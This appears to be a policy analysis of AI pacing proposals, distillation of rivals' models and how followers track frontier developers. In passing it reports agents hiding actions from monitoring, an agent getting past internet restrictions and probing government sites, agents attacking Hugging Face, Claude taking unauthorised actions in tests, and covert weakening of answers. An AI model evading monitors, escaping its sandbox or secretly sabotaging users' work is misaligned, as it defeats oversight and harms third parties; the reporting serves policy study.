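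Most of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In the researchers' experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. These two changes accounted for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models depend on extrapolation.

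Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than small ones. But smaller developers may still be able to make important discoveries. According to Barnett, the original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. The Transformer was already better at small scale, so a university group could have recognised its value, although Google and OpenAI were much better placed to benefit from it.

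Small experiments can mislead. Researchers at first recommended putting too much compute into larger models and too little into data, partly because they had derived their rule for dividing compute from small models. An outsider with eight chips may have no way to tell whether a result will hold at larger scale. A frontier developer can test it at that scale, and revenue from its public models pays for more of these tests.

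Useful experiments also need more computing power each year. Groups with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed about half of the techniques in Barnett's list. But the amount of hardware used to develop new techniques has been growing about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continued, the typical technique in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. Researchers with few chips could still adapt by choosing smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

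### Compute outside the frontier developers

Each outside group has little compute, but there are many of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. The AI labs at Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The five developers with the most compute therefore probably had less than half of the total.

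Most of the remaining compute ran video and advert recommendation systems, served customers of smaller AI companies, or trained models for images, biology and robotics, so it was not available for outside AI research. Nobody seems to know how much went to academic and open-source AI research. If it was 1% of what the five developers didn't use, outside researchers would have had the equivalent of around 80,000 H100s, based on Epoch's central estimate of about 16 million worldwide. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025, which would correspond to roughly 870,000 H100s.

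On these assumptions, all outside researchers together had less than a tenth of the research compute of one frontier developer. Their compute was scattered across thousands of organisations, so they could not have used it for one large training run. But 80,000 chips would give 10,000 groups eight H100s each, which would have been enough for about half of the techniques in Barnett's list.

Ten thousand groups would not make ten thousand times as many discoveries as one, because many would rely on the same few released models, and Lambert warns that similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A developer would also have to find the useful results among many papers, a lot of which might be as poor as the two that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. This favours methods that are easy to check, such as FlashAttention, which anyone can confirm gives the same answer in less time.

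Frontier developers are likely to take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI has been increasing its compute about fourfold a year, while the world total has grown about threefold. In Epoch's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and both grow at OpenAI's rate, their share doubles in two and a half years. Everyone else's compute would still grow more than tenfold in that time. If outside researchers kept their share of that remaining compute, they could run far more experiments, even as they fell further behind the frontier developers.

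## Rival developers who build on released models

Unlike most academic groups, rival developers have engineers who know how to run large training jobs and thousands of chips to run them on. Their staff can use another company's released model as a tool, for example to write and debug training code. They can also train their own model on the released model's answers, a method known as distillation.

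### Using a competitor's model as a tool

OpenAI's engineers used Anthropic's Claude Code before OpenAI launched GPT-5. Anthropic considered this a breach of its terms and withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It announced the decision on 1 August 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

OpenAI described its use of Claude as standard industry practice. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected its internal tools to Claude to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic agreed to let OpenAI keep access for benchmarking and safety tests.

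A comparison like this can show a developer where its model is weak, but it doesn't write training code, which Claude Code can do. It is unclear how much of the work on GPT-5 involved Claude. The case is therefore good evidence that engineers at a frontier developer wanted a competitor's tool, but not that the tool sped up GPT-5's arrival.

How much a rival gains depends on what its staff would otherwise use. OpenAI had coding models of its own, so it gained at most the difference between those and Claude. A developer whose best model is half a year behind would gain more. The gain could be largest at a company that had barred its staff from using its own models but still let them use other companies' models, because they would otherwise work without AI.

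Anthropic includes rivals' use of Claude in its risk assessments. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it considers whether a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other companies able to train frontier models. Anthropic counts its ban on such use as one reason to think the risk is limited, but concedes that it can monitor Claude much less well at other companies than at its own.

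### Training on a competitor's answers

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which saves compute. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious.

*China copiază și la AI* (Moise, 2026) describes a small example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had already built, so distillation added to Alibaba's work but did not replace it.

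Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described much larger efforts. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the questions concerned coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers for DeepSeek's own training.

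Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A rival can therefore start using a newly released model for training well before the end of the 14 days that Anthropic's own researchers must now wait to use one.

Even 13 million exchanges are a small amount of data for training a frontier model. If each contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 65 billion tokens, while developers pretrain large models on trillions. MiniMax still had to pretrain its own model. Claude's answers would have been most useful in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to write software and work as an agent.

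OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. It said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Three leading US developers reported such campaigns in February, according to Just Security.

These companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular companies through technical records, some of which matched the profiles of senior staff, but outsiders cannot check those records. More independent evidence suggests that distillation is common. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, says that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that the practice had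 spread from universities into industry, and that Chinese companies had built software to automate it.

Reuters also found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. None of this evidence shows how much the student models gained from American teacher models. Anthropic believes that the three developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models, but it has not published a measurement.

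### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can look for the effect of distillation by measuring how quickly other developers match a leading model. Most published figures compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* (2026) gives longer lags on two more specialised tests, one of cybersecurity and one of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

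The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models reached 89.6% of the performance of closed ones on average and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier (reported by Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag separately for each model.

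| What the figure compares | Period | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks and user ratings | May to September 2025 | Usually within 13 weeks | Eastwood |
| One model, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |

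The lag seems to have stopped shrinking. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, also based on the ECI, was three months, slightly less than the current figure.

Researchers calculate an open model's lag by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. This can make followers look closer than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't predict how long GLM's developer would need to reach that score. Researchers also usually measure lags from public release dates, which leaves out the weeks or months when only a closed developer's staff can use its model.

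The lag by itself is weak evidence about distillation. Followers that stay four months behind are improving about as fast as the leaders. They might be training on the leaders' answers, but published research, new hires and their own discoveries could have the same effect. A lag of only a few days could rule distillation out, because followers would not have had time to train on the new model, but four months is plenty of time, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests.

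Cases where a seller cuts off access to one skill but not others would be more informative. Fable 5's safeguards block much cybersecurity work but do not cover furniture assembly, and open models are equally far behind on both, further than on the combined index. The larger gap in cybersecurity would be expected if followers had been learning the skill from closed models. But since the gap is just as large in furniture assembly, open models may simply do worse on specialised tests, whatever their developers trained them on.

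Distillation could also distort benchmark comparisons. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, warned that distilled models can appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International. If it is easier for distilled models to learn the kinds of answers that benchmarks reward than to learn the underlying skill, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

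### If the leaders stopped

Another approach is to estimate how fast followers would move with nobody ahead of them. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that if US developers halted, Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current lead, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the US.

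At their present pace, Chinese developers would take four to eight months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. If they took a year instead, they would be moving at one third to two thirds of that pace. The estimate therefore implies that roughly a third to two thirds of their current speed comes from having the Americans ahead of them.

That is a large effect, but the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it combines distillation with the use of American algorithms. It also describes a complete halt, whereas under an internal-use limit US developers would continue to release better models that Chinese developers could learn from.

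Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese news report in which Zhang argues that distilling Claude can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly ever let a company take the lead. The Information reported instead that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

Zhang's argument is plausible for what a model learns from its teacher. A student model that learns to program from Claude's answers has no obvious way to learn what Claude cannot do. But its developer can add other training and original research. DeepSeek, for instance, invented a widely admired method that reduces the memory a model needs to run. Distillation could also help with original work if a company uses the compute it saves for new experiments.

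### Contracts and technical safeguards

Sellers try to stop rivals from using their models this way, starting with contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had a similar rule by January 2025, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*.

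A contract is most useful against a customer that signs up under its own name. Anthropic could cut off OpenAI because it knew which account to close. It does not sell Claude in China, but the three developers it accused used false accounts to get access, and new accounts replaced the ones it banned. Anthropic therefore also looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares what it finds with other developers.

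Distillation is not illegal, so the law currently does little to stop it. Anthropic wants Congress to ban industrial-scale distillation. US officials have threatened sanctions where they consider it theft of intellectual property, while Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards also restrict help with AI research. Automatic filters screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and frontier model development. Frontier model development covers work such as building the systems that prepare pretraining data, running a training job across many machines, or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might carry similar risks but have weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this problem was.

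At first, Anthropic applied the restriction on frontier development silently. Anthropic's original description, which Willison (2026) reproduces, lists several ways to weaken an answer, including rewriting the user's request and altering the model's internal activity as it responds. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected to the hidden restriction within hours. Goldman (2026) collected many of their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, then at a think tank, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried that it would harm academic research.

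Some of these complaints were about secrecy, because a scientist whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea was bad or Fable 5 had deliberately given poor help. Others were about the restriction itself. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the restriction would hold back medical research that depends on AI. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic's own staff could still use the model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep moving while Anthropic gained power over everyone else. He would have preferred that the leading developer restrict itself instead.

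Anthropic backed down on the secrecy and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had published a revised description of the safeguards. In Anthropic's apps, users now see a notice when the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason, unless the customer has chosen to let an older model answer. Anthropic warned that the filters might catch more harmless requests while it was refining the filters.

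It kept the restriction, arguing that the filters are narrow and should leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected. The filters may affect only a small share of requests, but Howard's objection would apply even if they never made a mistake.

The restriction seems to set a rival back by about a model generation, since the rival can still get help from the older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, using a corrected version of the training-code test described earlier, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5, without some of its safeguards) made the code about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, so a user who told it to keep going might recover part of the difference.

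If another company sells an equally good model without the filter, a rival can also switch to that model, and the main effect of Anthropic's restriction is that Anthropic loses a customer. A visible filter is fairer to honest users, but it also lets a rival see exactly when to switch.

### Effects on the leader and on the field

If MiniMax trains a better coding model on Claude's answers, it moves closer to the frontier, but Anthropic learns nothing from answers its own model wrote. This kind of training, called distillation, can therefore increase the number of companies near the frontier without making the best model improve any faster.

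Burtsev's model of several developers helps to show when followers would speed up the leader too. In the earlier invented example, two developers each got 0.6 from their own models and 0.5 from each other, which put both above the threshold of 1. If only the follower learned from the other company, the leader would have just 0.6, and its gains would shrink with each generation. The follower's gains would eventually shrink as well, because the help it received would be shrinking. If the leader gets $b$ back from the follower, the condition for growing gains becomes:

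$$0.6 + \sqrt{0.5\,b} > 1$$

The leader would need to get more than 0.32 back, or about two thirds of what it gives. The clearest way to get this back is through published research. Chinese developers often describe their methods in detail, and AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in research that makes models more efficient. A US developer can use those published methods in its next model.

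Competition from a close follower also gives the leader a reason to release sooner and spend more on research, but it may take revenue that would have paid for that research. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, some investors wondered whether leading still made sense if a fast follower could do nearly as well for an eighth of the cost. So far, leading has paid well. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models took nearly 96% of the revenue even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. These data come from one platform that handles about 1% of spending on running AI models, and its users are probably more willing than most to try open models.

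That advantage may be weaker now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. If many customers switch to such models, distillation could slow the leader down by cutting the revenue that pays for its research.

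The number of companies near the frontier matters most when the leader wants to slow down. If an internal-use limit halves the leader's pace and a rival four months behind keeps its present speed, the rival catches up in eight months. After that, the limit no longer controls how fast the best model improves. But if much of the rival's speed comes from copying the leader, the rival will slow down too and may never overtake the leader. A government deciding whether to limit its own developers would therefore need to know how much followers depend on the leader, which the lag figures do not measure.

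## Limits on internal use and the channels each one leaves open

Most proposals for slowing AI research appeared between June and December 2026, and they restrict different things. Some would forbid staff to use AI or make them use older models, others would divide up a developer's compute, and two would give competitors access to the leader's best model. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that people find it much easier to say they favour it than to defend any one mechanism. The mechanisms also differ in how they affect sales, usage data, outside research and rivals. Some would leave all these channels unchanged, and a few would widen them.

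### No AI in AI research

The strictest rule, which AI Futures Project describes as the extreme case in its August 2026 post on pacing US developers, would forbid a developer to use any AI for AI research. Staff would have to write training code, choose experiments and interpret the results themselves. This would break the core feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. It would also prevent a model with unintended goals from sabotaging research or passing those goals on to its successor.

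Training already uses AI at several stages, so the effect of a ban on using AI for research would depend heavily on its wording. For example, a reward model grades answers during reinforcement learning, and an older model writes synthetic data. A ban that covered both uses would stop much of today's training and come close to a general pause. If the ban exempted them, staff could relabel research as an exempt use. A team could have a model design ten thousand practice problems, which is research work, and call it data preparation.

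AI Futures proposes that auditors with deep access to a company review what its models do and decide which activity counts as AI research. It thinks this is feasible after some iteration. Large groups of coding agents leave logs and use a lot of compute, so they are hard to hide from someone inside the company. But logs can be incomplete. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

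Under a ban on using AI for internal research, customers would still pay, their sessions would still produce usage data, and outside researchers could still use the newest public model and publish what they find. If the ban covered only a developer's own models, staff could also buy access to a competitor's, as OpenAI's engineers did with Claude Code. AI Futures' wording rules this out by covering every AI, but a rival in another country could keep automating its research.

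### Models at least nine months old

AI Futures considers a milder rule more sustainable for a country acting alone. The rule would let developers use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

In the earlier example of Model A, customers could use the model for their own research from March, but the developer's staff had to wait until October. AI Futures counts this reversal of the usual order as an advantage, because society would have time to respond to a model before it started speeding up its developer's research.

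The reversal also means that, for seven months, almost anyone may have a better research assistant than the developer's own staff. A doctoral student could use Model A in April, and so could a rival outside the law's reach, as far as the model's safeguards allowed. Even a rival that used only free open-weight models would probably be better equipped than the developer's staff, since the best of these models are only about four months behind on average.

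The faster models are improving, the more the rule slows the developer, because a nine-month-old model is further behind a new one. In AI Futures' modelling, the rule therefore slows progress more at high levels of capability, where AI Futures thinks the danger is greatest, than at lower ones. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate might also accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow the developer very little.

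The rule needs a clear definition of when a model finishes training. Cursor updates its coding agent every few hours, and any developer could have trained an old model further as recently as last week. If further training reset a model's age, staff could not fix faults in the models they may use, but if it didn't, a developer could keep improving an "old" model indefinitely. AI Futures mentions capping a model's capability score as an alternative, which avoids this problem but requires reliable tests. It adds that a fixed cap would have to be fairly high to be feasible in one country.

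Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a much shorter delay of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a first step, and the company may lengthen it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that alignment, security and safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what qualifies.

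These waits would shorten the staff's head start but probably not reverse it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. A 14-day wait would have cut that lead to thirteen weeks, and a 90-day wait to about two.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waits in AI Futures' latest model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because staff keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The exact figures depend on speculative forecasting, but the delays would also be small for any company that trains new models frequently. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock conclude that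 his proposal would not provide that much time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

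### A minimum share of compute for customers

AI Futures also proposes an external-inference floor. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers, and at least another 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do research. The developer could keep earning revenue while this work slowed sharply.

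Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research in 2025. Cutting that share to 5% would be a 12-fold reduction, or slightly less if some of the 60% was already safety work. The table shows a developer that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year.

| Time since the floor began | Total compute | Research compute without the floor | Research compute with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
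| Start | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 year | 300 | 180 | 15 |
| 2 years | 900 | 540 | 45 |
| 2.3 years | 1,200 | 720 | 60 |

The developer's total compute must grow 12-fold to restore the research compute it had before the rule. With compute tripling every year, this takes $\ln 12 / \ln 3$, or about 2.3 years. After that, the developer has more research compute than it ever had before the rule. The floor keeps research compute about 2.3 years behind where it would have been, but does not lower its growth rate as long as revenue keeps paying for more compute.

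The delay depends on how fast total compute grows. Research compute would recover in 1.8 years if the total quadrupled every year, or 3.6 years if it only doubled. The floor could itself speed up or slow that growth. In the example, the developer has 70 units to sell instead of 40, so its revenue rises by three quarters if prices stay the same. But every frontier developer would be selling more at the same time, which would lower prices, and customers and investors would probably pay less for models that had almost stopped improving. If revenue fell enough, the floor would slow the growth of compute as well.

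AI Futures also assumes that some of the published safety research would improve models' capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The cut would then be sixfold, and recovery would take about 1.6 years.

None of these figures translates directly into a delay in capabilities. For instance, human researchers could choose their few experiments more carefully. But AI Futures models the floor as starting once AI has fully automated software engineering, when research would depend much more on compute to run AI agents.

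To hold research compute at its reduced level, a government would have to keep tightening the rule. With total compute tripling every year, the 5% share would have to fall to 1.7% after one year and about 0.6% after two. AI Futures wants the government to measure frontier capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. That would work better than a fixed percentage, but officials would have to lower the research share repeatedly, against companies whose revenue was growing.

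The requirement to publish is meant to make it unprofitable to pass off capabilities research as safety research. The two are often hard to tell apart, and many projects are both. If a developer had to publish everything from this part of its compute, it would pay the full cost of any capabilities research it did there and share the benefit with all its competitors. Outside researchers and rivals abroad would gain a large new supply of code and results. Developers might also avoid testing safety methods on their best systems for fear of revealing how those systems work, so AI Futures would allow some exceptions and start with a floor of about 5% for published safety research.

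*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises 23 policy ideas from the Institute for Progress, which would move resources in the same direction without setting a percentage. But the institute also wants to extend the US lead in AI, which is hard to combine with taking compute away from American research.

### Data that comes back from customers

Compute that serves customers can still help research. AI Futures gives the example of an outside firm that runs a developer's model to generate training data and sends the data back. The firm might run the model on a million programming tasks, keep the attempts that pass their tests, and sell them to the developer. The compute used would count towards the 70% for customers, although the developer would have got the same data by running the model itself. A developer could also train on its customers' logs.

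AI Futures would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. Auditors would check that external inference really was external and that developers used neither kind of data in training. AI Futures thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough.

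This is the only proposal here that would close the usage-data route. It would be hard to enforce, because a developer needs some records of what customers do in order to fix bugs and catch misuse. An engineer who sees in those records that the model keeps failing at a certain kind of task can write new practice tasks without copying any logs. An auditor would find this much harder to detect than a training file made of customer conversations.

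A ban on buying data would still not cover data that a customer publishes for free. Two frontier developers could also sell each other access, so that each company's staff did research with the other's model and both companies counted the use as external. The promises about data would not clearly stop this, because the staff would be buying help with code and experiments rather than training data. A rule on which models staff may use would stop it, so a government that wanted to close both routes would need to combine that rule with the floor.

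AI Futures' simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by raising the floor to 100%. Developers could then sell access to existing models but could not train new ones, and any compute they couldn't sell would sit idle. Engineers would still find ways to serve customers with fewer chips. Developers might also generate large amounts of training data before the pause and use it afterwards. Revenue would keep coming in, and if developers spent it on chips, they would have far more compute for research when the pause ended.

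### Giving competitors the leader's model

Jeremy Howard, who objected to Fable 5's restrictions on AI research, proposed nearly the opposite rule in June. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. He argued that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance" and that no company could gain a dangerous advantage over the others. Howard did not want a slowdown himself. According to Willison (2026), who reproduces his posts, he thinks recursive AI progress should be as open as possible, and he proposed the rule for companies that claim to want a slowdown.

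Howard's argument about the frontier works only if nobody can overtake the leader. Suppose developer A has the best model and B is slightly behind. B's staff use A's model, along with B's own chips and data, to build a better one, which advances the frontier. B must then stop using its new model for research, but A may start, and the two can keep overtaking each other. The rule would probably prevent any one company from getting far ahead, which was half of Howard's aim, but the field as a whole could still advance about as fast as before.

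Someone would also have to decide which model was best. A developer could escape the rule by keeping its strongest model off public rankings, so auditors would need to test unreleased models too. Since Howard's wording covers only the top model, the leading developer's staff could still use their previous model.

A further-reaching proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a company that uses a model internally to offer the same model to researchers at other AI companies. The aim is to give each company less reason to invest in models that do AI research, since competitors would share the benefit. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better data on scientific research. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a stronger science model than DeepMind's. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the same coding model with its own data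 and beat Anthropic.

Its author thinks this would be fairly easy to check, because a regulator would only have to confirm that outsiders were getting the same model as staff. A company might still offer a weakened version or charge a prohibitively high price. Rivals might also hesitate to run unpublished research through a competitor's servers.

The author concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because it would help companies that had fallen behind. In the earlier two-developer example, each developer would get a bigger boost from the other and keep the full boost from its own models.

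Over a longer period, the rule might weaken companies' incentive to build coding models, since the models would no longer give them a private advantage in research. But coding models earn a great deal of money, as the author acknowledges, so companies would still want to build them. The rule would not reduce those earnings, and rivals would start paying for models that the developer currently keeps to itself. It seems better suited to preventing one company from getting far ahead than to slowing all of them.

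### Limits on the models themselves

Some proposals would limit how capable a developer's next model may become, regardless of how the developer improves it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies agree on common limits and not exceed them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

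Revenue, usage data and outside discoveries could help a developer reach such a limit sooner, but they would not allow the developer to exceed it, so this approach is much harder to get around by those routes. The approach does depend on how progress is measured. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software without making it much better at predicting text, so perplexity alone would miss much recent progress. Pachocki says the limits should use other measurements as well.

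AI Futures would prefer to limit risk directly if a government could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's activities, and the company would have to keep that risk below a threshold such as 1% per month. Developers could then move faster when they had good evidence of safety. AI Futures admits that the assessors could miss risks that arise elsewhere, for example when competitors steal a developer's model or distil it. The assessors would also have to withstand pressure from companies and the government.

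Amodei's plan includes safety thresholds, independent testing, a government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He rejects a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

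Others want a ban or a pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out AI Futures' more recent position, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. A deal with China would address the channel through foreign rivals, which no domestic rule can close.

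### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and their customers barely noticed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other uses one by one. For a short time, the suspension worked much like a limit on internal use, although its purpose was security.

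OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued. Work on products for customers also continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios describes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) as the product of the company's largest training run so far.

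The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes this as the company's second halt in three months and reports that OpenAI expects to need more.

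OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's reference to "internal inference" suggests that customers kept their access throughout. If so, they kept paying and producing usage data, and outside researchers could use Astra while OpenAI's staff could not. Once the pause ended, OpenAI could have trained on any logs it had collected during it.

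Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests, the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though some high-risk training environments were still pending review.

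In the autumn Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches notes that the company kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of sales bring in about $7.7 billion. Most of that covers the company's costs, but the money keeps coming in when training is delayed. In June, the blogger manton (2026) had remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a general pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

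Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot tell when pretraining starts. But Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. METR's agreement to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices may make later promises easier to check.

Anthropic has affected the public routes in one way, by recently putting the general release of some new frontier models on hold until it has better safeguards against misuse. This delays the revenue, usage data and outside research that those models would bring, while sales of existing models continue. Holding back a model that staff can use in the meantime, as they could with Mythos, is almost the reverse of an internal-use limit.

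Rivals could keep working during all of these pauses. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The actual pauses lasted days or weeks, too short to show whether a competitor would have used the time to get ahead.

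The table compares the proposals with OpenAI's September pause.

| Rule | What someone must check | Money | Usage data | Outside research | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in AI research | Every use of AI by research staff | Open | Open | Open | Those outside the law can still use AI |
| Only models at least nine months old | Which model staff use, and when its training ended | Open | Open | Open, with newer models than staff may use | Those outside the law can use newer models |
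| Wait of 14 to 90 days | The same, for a shorter period | Open | Open | Open | Little change |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute and where its data comes from | Open, with more compute to sell | Closed if the data rules hold | Wider, through published work | Can buy access and read published work |
| The leader abstains and others get access | Which model is best, including unreleased ones | Open | Open | Wider | Wider |
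| Internal model transparency | Whether outsiders get the model that staff use | Wider, since rivals pay too | Open | Little change | Much wider |
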